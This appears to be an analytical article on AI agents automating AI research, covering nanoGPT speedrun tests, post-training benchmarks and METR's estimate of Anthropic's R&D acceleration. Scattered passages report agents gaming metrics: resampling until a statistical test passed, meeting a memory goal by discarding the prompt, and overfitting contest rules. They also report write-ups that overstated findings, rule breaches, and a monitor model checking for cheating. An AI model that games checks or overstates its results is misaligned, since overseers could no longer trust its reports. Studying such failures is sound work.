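METR asked whether the same money would have achieved more if spent on human engineers. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and human engineers would make the same progress. Agents find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down, so they make more progress than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

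To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours and saved a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, and raised those estimates to match the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. If *G*(*x*) is the percentage an agent saves after spending *x* dollars, the horizon is the point where

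*G*(*x*) = *x* / 2,500

This was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, which had saved about 1.3% by that point. At the same rate, $10,000 of human work would have saved 4%, well over twice as much as Opus 4.8 did.

The result depends heavily on the human rate. If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 and GPT-5.5's to $160, which reverses their order. At $10,000 for each 1%, the horizons are $14,400 and $9,400 respectively, and Opus 4.8's exceeds the run's whole budget. The human figure is probably too low, since it leaves out the research behind borrowed ideas and much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about the problem. One of the two contributors estimated 500 hours of such background work over a year. The horizon also counts changes that the maintainer would reject, which overstates the agents' performance.

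Two features of the test put the agents at a disadvantage. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a less wasteful setup could have done the same work for much less, but doubts that this would have raised the final speedup. Record 78 already included improvements made by agents, so some of the easiest gains for an agent were probably gone.

METR tried to ensure that the models weren't copying known answers. It excluded earlier runs that started from record 12, in which Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named them. METR also asked the models about records after number 78, and none showed any knowledge of them.

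### Ten thousand runs on the optimizer track

The speedrun has another track that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedule, the initial parameter values and related settings. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for AI research, describes two agents' work on this track in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks in the spring, making about 10,000 runs and using about 14,000 GPU-hours in total.

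Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, against a human baseline of 2,990. The better result saved 60 steps, or 2%. About 20 of those came from a late round of pruning, in which Claude Code removed parts of its own optimizer that were hurting performance and retuned some of the rest. The agents seldom pruned unless someone prompted them. They tended to add components and had a poor sense of how these interacted.

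In one phase, Prime Intellect told the agents that every idea had to be new, so they could not recombine methods from the leaderboard, published papers or their own earlier runs. The agents produced plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. Their records came from the other phases, when they could read human submissions, and a human contributor had recently posted the central method in the winning code. Claude Code found that method only because it had stopped working and a restart made it look at new submissions.

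This is weaker evidence about creativity than it may seem, because the agents also tested ideas badly. When they tried a new optimizer, they often tuned the settings specific to it without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have discarded good methods. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate came down, although some optimizers catch up during that phase. Human contributors also imported or adapted most of the ideas behind the main speedrun.

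The agents were only partly autonomous. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress, but in some cases to restart an agent, correct a breach of the rules or move an agent off a method it had fixated on. In its first run, Claude Code spent about 22 hours in total stopped and waiting for instructions, although its written rules required it to continue.

### Eighteen models without the internet

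Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger test on the same track in August 2026, with 153 runs across 18 models. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and lasted up to eight days. This time the agents had no internet access, so they could use human methods only if they remembered them. They started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human submission needed 2,600.

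Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap:

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690

The runs differed greatly in length, so the table also shows each agent's progress after 24 hours. The step counts are from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Best record | Gap closed | Days taken | Record after 24 hours | Gap closed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
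| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 | 3,010 | 41% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 | 3,045 | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 | 3,180 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 | 3,160 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 | 3,234 | 8% |

Half of Fable 5's lead over the baseline came after the first day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point could easily be chance, but the difference between either of them and GPT-5.5 could not. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so these are best rather than typical results. The agent software seems to matter less than the model. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of software for each of three models and found that the choice had little effect on the final records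 compared with the noise.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, close to ones already in the literature, but the stronger models tested them better. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful normalization step because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and ran eight only when the result looked promising enough. They also retried ideas that had failed earlier once the recipe had changed. When single changes stopped helping Fable 5, it began to test pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

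The 82% looks very different from METR's 1.5%, mostly because the tasks differ. METR's agents started from the record, where people had already taken the known gains, while Prime Intellect's started 690 steps behind it. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8.3% in Prime Intellect's test and the training time by 1.5% in METR's. Fewer steps also don't guarantee less training time, since the optimizer track doesn't limit how long a step takes. Savings from optimizers may also shrink in larger models, as Wen and colleagues found.

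The results of NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, are closer to those of METR's test. Agents get about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs, also without internet access, and their progress is compared with five months of human progress on the speedrun. According to Prime Intellect's summary, the agents recovered less than 10% of the human progress.

### How many records are luck

To claim a record in the August test, an agent had to train its recipe eight times, on seeds it could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 rather than the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe that doesn't truly reach the target has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

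The margin also indicates how noisy the runs are. A one-in-a-thousand chance corresponds to 3.1 standard deviations, so the average of eight runs must have a standard deviation of about 0.00141/3.1, or 0.00046. A single run is √8 times as noisy, so its standard deviation is about 0.0013.

With noise of that size, a looser rule would let recipes pass by luck. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses a similar optimizer task, but its harness trains once, stops at the first check with a loss of 3.28 or less, and records that step as the score. A recipe with a true loss of 3.2813 at the step where it claims to finish would reach 3.28 in about one run out of six, and an agent that tried ten such recipes would have an 82% chance of at least one success. The same recipe would almost never pass under the eight-run rule.

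Even a strict rule lets some false records through if agents make enough claims. If *n* claims each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, the expected number of false records is *n*/1,000, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Karten and colleagues describe a run of Kimi K3 that set 19 valid records in 85.5 hours. If each of the 153 runs made 20 claims, all for recipes that only just fell short, the 3,060 claims would produce about three false records, with a 95% chance of at least one. A single run with 20 such claims would have only a 2% chance of at least one. The true numbers are probably lower, because many claims will have been for recipes that were really better or clearly worse.

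This calculation assumes that each claim was tested on independently drawn seeds, but the same eight official seeds were used each time. Some agents discovered that two recipes run on the same seed tend to do well or badly together, which let them detect small differences with fewer runs. If the official seeds happen to give unusually good results, they will inflate the scores of one recipe after another, and false records will come in clusters. Rerunning the final recipes on new seeds would reveal this.

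Luck probably doesn't improve a record by much. The public leaderboard had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own check. An error of a few dozen steps is small compared with Fable 5's 564, though it could change the order of models with similar scores.

### Auto-Research Arena

The speedrun and autoresearch each measure one thing. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns autoresearch into nine tasks. In each task, the agent must reduce one quantity, such as the number of parameters, the training time or the memory needed to answer a request. The model's validation loss must stay below 1.05 bits per byte, which is slightly above the starting program's loss, and other such quantities must stay within set limits. Each search gets 100 experiments, each with up to ten minutes of training.

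Six agent systems were compared, each using Claude Opus 5 and then GPT-6 Astra. A simple method that keeps one program and tries one change at a time ranked second with both models, ahead of most of the systems that manage teams or populations of programs. *AutoScientists* ranked first with Opus 5 but fifth with GPT-6 Astra, when it used only about 30 of its 100 experiments on average. More complicated search methods evidently don't bring reliable gains yet, though the exact ranking is uncertain because every experiment used the same seed.

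With Opus 5, the best programs cut the number of parameters from 50 million to 13 million and the time to reach the required loss from 600 seconds to 210. Some of these savings came from using up the permitted drop in quality. One search in a follow-up test stopped at a loss of 1.0497, so close to the limit of 1.05 that a different seed might well have disqualified the result.

Another result met the written goal in a way few engineers would want. The task was to reduce the memory a model keeps while it reads a prompt of 1,536 tokens and writes 512 more. The simple search cut this from 33,790 KiB to 1 KiB, or half a byte per token. That is too little to record which tokens the prompt contained, so the model must have discarded most of the prompt. It still met the quality requirement, presumably because nearby words are enough to predict most text that well.

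Chen and colleagues also checked whether the gains lasted. They took six programs found with ten minutes of training and trained them for an hour, alongside the starting program. After 30 minutes, all six were ahead, having matched the starting program's loss with 28% to 43% less of the resource they were meant to save. But they had all fallen behind the starting program by the end of the hour.

| Program optimized for | Found by | Loss after 60 minutes |
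|---|---|---|
| Starting program | – | 0.9295 |
| Training time | Simple search | 0.9662 |
| Training time | *AutoScientists* | 0.9647 |
| Training data | GEAR | 0.9478 |
| Training data | Simple search | 0.9765 |
| Number of updates | *AutoScientists* | 0.9409 |
| Number of updates | Simple search | 0.9365 |

The learning-rate schedules, which the agents had tuned for short runs, explain much of this. In one program, the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, and the loss was 0.9647 at both 30 and 60 minutes. Stretching the schedule to fit a longer run might restore some of the advantage, but Chen and colleagues retrained the programs without such changes.

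When they instead gave an agent a library of the earlier discoveries and let it search with one-hour trials, the best program reached a loss of 0.9112, compared with 0.9295 for the starting program. This suggests the earlier ideas were useful even though the finished programs did not transfer. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the search selected the program by the same loss and they did not retune the starting program.

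### Failure rates in older and newer models

The table reports these tests separately because they measured different kinds of failure. Each figure for logged savings adds up the savings from the main changes that METR lists.

| Models | What the search reported | Later check | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 | Faster training | 40 or more new runs | All of the gain |
| GPT-5.5 | Savings of about 1.65% | 40 or more new runs | About 40% of the gain |
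| Opus 4.8 | Savings of about 1.95% | 40 or more new runs | About 25% of the gain |
| GPT-5.5 | The confirmed 1% | Maintainer's review | About 50% of the gain |
| Opus 4.8 | The confirmed 1.5% | Maintainer's review | About 40% of the gain |
| Agents in Auto-Research Arena | Six programs tuned in ten-minute runs | One hour of training | Six of six |

Newer models are much less likely to mistake noise for improvement. None of the gains that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 logged were real, while most of their successors' gains were. METR made only one long run per model, so these shares are rough, but Prime Intellect's traces also suggest this trend. Prime Intellect's instructions gave the agents a noise estimate that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself instead. Those runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

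Overfitting to the contest has been harder to eliminate. The maintainer rejected changes that accounted for about half of the speedup that survived METR's new runs. An agent that ran more seeds would not avoid this, because the rejected changes really did reach 3.28 sooner. The programs in Auto-Research Arena failed after an hour, even though the models behind the benchmark were newer still. No test gave older models the same task, so it's unclear whether this kind of failure has become rarer.

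Open cheating may have declined, at least under supervision. Prime Intellect designed its August rules to prevent tricks seen in earlier runs, such as taking more samples until a recipe passed the statistical test. A separate model checked the new runs every hour, and the company switched it off after it had produced hundreds of reports without finding any cheating. The stricter rules may partly explain the decline.

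Some of the newer models' progress could also come from training on the benchmark. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning on the nanoGPT speedrun, rewarding it for reaching a loss of 3.28 sooner. METR notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains its models on the speedrun. If they do, the same models would probably make smaller improvements to a company's own pipeline, which was not in their training.

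## Agents on post-training, open research tasks and work inside AI laboratories

The speedrun and autoresearch cover pretraining, the first large run, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training turns this base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. An agent working on post-training can change the training examples and the training method as well as the code. No single loss works for every post-training method, so the agent has to train a model and then test it, and the test becomes part of the harness.

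### PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench, released in March 2026, asks an agent to post-train a small base model for one of seven tests, such as school mathematics or Python programming, with one GPU and ten hours. There are four base models, so a full assessment takes 28 runs. The overall score gives more weight to tests on which the official post-trained versions of these models improved least over the base models.

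*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained by GPT-5.4 scored 23.2. The base models score 7.5 without this training and the official versions score 51.1, so the agent closed 36% of the gap. A set of tools that imposed a fixed procedure for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records raised this to 45%. The comparison favours the agent in that it trains a separate model for each of the seven tests, while an official model has to do well on all of them. But the agent was limited to one GPU and ten hours, and the official models' developers were not.

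Agents in this benchmark guide their work with the same test that produces their final score, so the score can't show how much they overfit. Yu and colleagues found that their agent spent much of its early effort matching the test's prompt format and looking for data similar to the test. Learning the expected format helps a model on that test but doesn't add knowledge.

### Athanor and its sealed tests

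In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team from ByteDance and three American universities gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each and the shared goal of raising the average score of a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The score covered mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, following instructions and multi-step tasks in a simulated household. The agents could request the score at any time and read every graded answer, but they couldn't change the evaluator or use any other model, and software screened their training data for test questions. The team also held out a second suite of six matching tasks, which the agents did not know existed.

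The table shows the scores that the team measured after the 104-hour search, with the same settings for every model.

| Model | Suite the agents saw | Held-out suite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen's official instruct model | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen's official reasoning model | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' score drops by 19.1 points on the held-out suite, and the official instruct model's drops by 18.6, so nearly all of the agents' drop comes from harder questions rather than overfitting. The remaining half point is well within the noise. But Qwen's developers may have tuned the instruct model to familiar public tests, in which case the comparison would hide some overfitting in both models.

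Luck in choosing the winner also explained little of the 50-point gain. When the agents retested 23 of their best models, the winner's curse appeared again, but the first score was on average only 0.4 points higher than the later ones.

The average hides large differences between tasks. The agents trained their model on worked solutions to the household tasks, and it beat the official model on those tasks by a wide margin. With the household tasks excluded, it trailed the official model by 3.7 points on the suite the agents saw and 4.2 points on the held-out suite, under the output limits that applied during the search. Its logic scores were about 15 to 17 points lower than the official model's.

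Every stage of the agents' recipe was a known method. They fine-tuned the model on public examples, applied reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of several agents' models, and trained the result on its own shortest correct answers. Much of the public data came from stronger models, so the agents benefited from those models indirectly even though they couldn't query one. The starter code alone, without any research by the agents, closed 40% of the gap to the official model on the visible suite and 30% on the held-out one.

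One agent did find a fault that the starter recipe would not have fixed. Its model fell into repetitive loops when it always chose the most likely next word, as the evaluator required on five of the six tasks. Reinforcement learning was using randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop. The agent generated a quarter of the training answers with the evaluator's method and rebuilt its problem set, and the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The average held up in the final measurement, which used random sampling on every task, and this suggests that the gain did not depend on one evaluator's method.

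The search cost about $11,800, including 9% for the agents' own computation. Reaching a score of 60 cost about $2,400, and the last six points cost another $8,000. All four agents settled on the same main source of data within the first hour, and they never compared two sources while keeping everything else the same. They checked the format and difficulty of their examples but rarely checked whether the answers were right. There was only one campaign, so it's hard to say how much the results of a second would differ.

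### Gains in one domain and losses in another

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code at once. In each of five rounds, an agent picks training data from the public site Hugging Face, fine-tunes the model and reads its scores in each domain. The training method is fixed apart from a few settings. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, measure the result. They use a different benchmark for code and different questions from the same benchmark for each of the other domains.

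The team tried three agents on three base models and judged each run by the round with the best visible average. Averaged over models and domains, Claude Code with Opus 5 gained 2.3 points on the held-out tests, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6, and CheetahClaw with a small DeepSeek model lost 0.3. The next table gives the changes for the Qwen model that Athanor's agents also trained.

| Agent | Math | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code |
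|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | −4.4 | +1.4 | +4.3 | 0.0 | +6.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.2 | −0.4 | +2.8 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| CheetahClaw, DeepSeek | −8.7 | −1.5 | +4.7 | +4.1 | +1.4 |

Mathematics scores were lower in the last round than at the start for all nine combinations of agent and base model, in one case by more than 16 points. An agent that saw only its medical score would have reported a success. Some of the medical gain is also doubtful, because the largest increase, 14.8 points, came partly from a model learning to end its answers with an option letter, which it had often failed to do.

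Agents continued for too many rounds more often than they overfitted to particular questions. In the case that Wang and colleagues plotted round by round, visible and held-out scores moved in the same direction, and on code the held-out score rose more. But in seven of the nine combinations, the best visible average came before the last round, and 24 of the 45 domain scores were lower at the end than in that best round. Simply keeping the best checkpoint avoids this loss, but it doesn't remove the trade-offs between domains.

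The gain of 2.3 points in ParetoRSI-Gym is much smaller than Athanor's 39 on held-out tests, but the setups differed. Athanor's agents ran 500 jobs, could rewrite the training method and started from a model that scored 9.2. In ParetoRSI-Gym, an agent got five rounds with at most 40,000 examples per round, and the same base model already scored 65 in both mathematics and code.

### Inventing a method and choosing an experiment

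Models could do well in these tests using known recipes. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave them the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior knowledge of the method, so their results provide little evidence about whether models can invent one.

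*TasteVal*, published the same month by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), points the other way. In its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model draws conclusions, so differences in programming skill matter less. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

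Both results can be right, because choosing informative experiments is a different skill from having an unusual idea. Suppose each experiment costs *c* and has a probability *q* of testing the idea that works. The expected cost of finding it is

*c*/*q*

If an agent needs 2.3 times less compute per experiment than a person but is ten times less likely to think of the right idea, it will use 10/2.3, or about 4.3, times as much compute to find it. On a task where everyone would try much the same ideas, the agent would use about 2.3 times less compute than the person.

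TasteVal compares a model with experts who attempted the same tasks, whereas Epoch AI compares agents with a successful method, selected from the many things researchers had tried. A single expert with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of that method's gain. The 15% is therefore good evidence that these agents can't yet replace a research field, but weaker evidence that they are worse than one researcher.

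Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an open task on which agents did far better than people, studying how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

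Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment on records of real research sessions. In 129 cases where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. By these figures, the judge would prefer a model's suggestions overall only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's steps were unhelpful. The 64% is therefore not a win rate for ordinary research, but it is useful for comparing models, since Opus 4.5 had scored 51% five months earlier.

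Overconfidence also appeared in METR's test of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning problem, which is summarized in a page of notes titled *METR*. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. METR estimated that this would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. But the model was a poor judge of which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

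### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

Anthropic gives each new model it releases a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the program as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

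This is ordinary code search with a very capable generator, and the comparison between models is informative because they all started from the same program. The 52-fold speedup depends on how much room the starting code left for improvement, so it is not a forecast for real training, as Anthropic says. If the faster program does the same arithmetic at the same precision, the original can't have been using more than 1/52, or 1.9%, of the chip's capacity. Under the same conditions, a pipeline that already uses 40% could become at most 2.5 times as fast. The agent could go further by lowering the precision or changing the algorithm, but then the correctness checks matter much more.

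The human comparison stops at eight hours, so it doesn't show what an engineer could do in a month. The published description mentions only the checks used during the search and gives no results on held-out tests, other hardware or larger models, where many of the older gains shrank.

Anthropic's other internal figures are less direct evidence about training efficiency. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true fourfold speedup of all their work very unlikely.

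### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR (2026) reviewed a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that claim. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that its task-based evaluations were starting to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). The private version of this statement was less certain. Its central estimate of the speedup was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

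METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed its employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

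Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, as its main measure. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

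*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If that means 80% of the increase over the old pace, AI alone would contribute the following:

| Estimated pace, old pace = 1 | Pace with only AI's share of the increase |
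|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 |

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information. METR says the redactions cover a majority of the evidence it found most informative, though it adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic says the material could help other developers move faster. An independent group's reading of secret evidence is worth more than a company's own summary, but nobody else can tell whether the hidden data would support 1.3 or 3, neither of which would surprise METR.

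### The case for a break with the older record

Most older searches changed one component, and in well-tuned systems a single search typically saved around 1%, as AlphaEvolve's kernel did in Gemini's training. Agents can now change data, methods and code together. Athanor's model kept its gain on tests that the agents didn't know existed, and few of the older searches passed a check this strict. METR's estimate covers a whole company's progress, so it already accounts for the parts of the work that AI didn't change.

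Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If methods supplied a share *s* of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

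(1 + *s*)/*s*

This factor is 3 if *s* is one half and 2.5 if *s* is two thirds. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and experimental compute hasn't sped up, labor has to increase by the square of the factor for methods. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3 for methods, which gives 4 to 9 for labor. She then raises the labor estimate to about 10 because easy improvements run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12.

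That agreement is interesting, but staff estimates have been doubtful before, and the calculation starts from the disputed factor of two. If it starts from 1.32 instead, with *s* at one half, methods need to improve 1.64 times as fast and labor has to rise by a factor of only 2.7, without allowing for easy improvements running out.

### The case that the record still holds

The largest new gains came from starting points with a lot of room for improvement: a raw base model, and a training program that must have been very slow. On a pipeline that people had already tuned, the best agent in METR's own speedrun test achieved a saving of 1.5%. Athanor's agents used known methods to match an official model from 2025, but did not come close to the same developer's reasoning model. When Epoch AI asked for a new method, the agents mostly failed. The write-ups that overstated results and the supervision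 method that didn't transfer cleanly are also familiar failures.

METR's estimate measures something different from code search. Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write tools, fix crashes and run experiments that people have chosen, and they review much of what it produces. This work can speed up research even if Claude never edits the training pipeline unattended. The index also consists of well-specified tasks, and if Anthropic's researchers use some of the same benchmarks to decide which changes to keep, the index isn't a fully held-out test.

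Much of the disagreement disappears when the size of gains is considered separately from their frequency. Seventy improvements of 1% double a pipeline's efficiency if they multiply fully, though Gundlach and colleagues found that savings often overlap. A company that finds and confirms such improvements twice as fast will progress faster even if each one is as small as earlier ones. There is fairly good public evidence that gains have become more frequent, but much weaker evidence that the typical change to a well-tuned pipeline has become larger or less likely to fail later. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how many of its agents' training changes it tested, kept and later withdrew.
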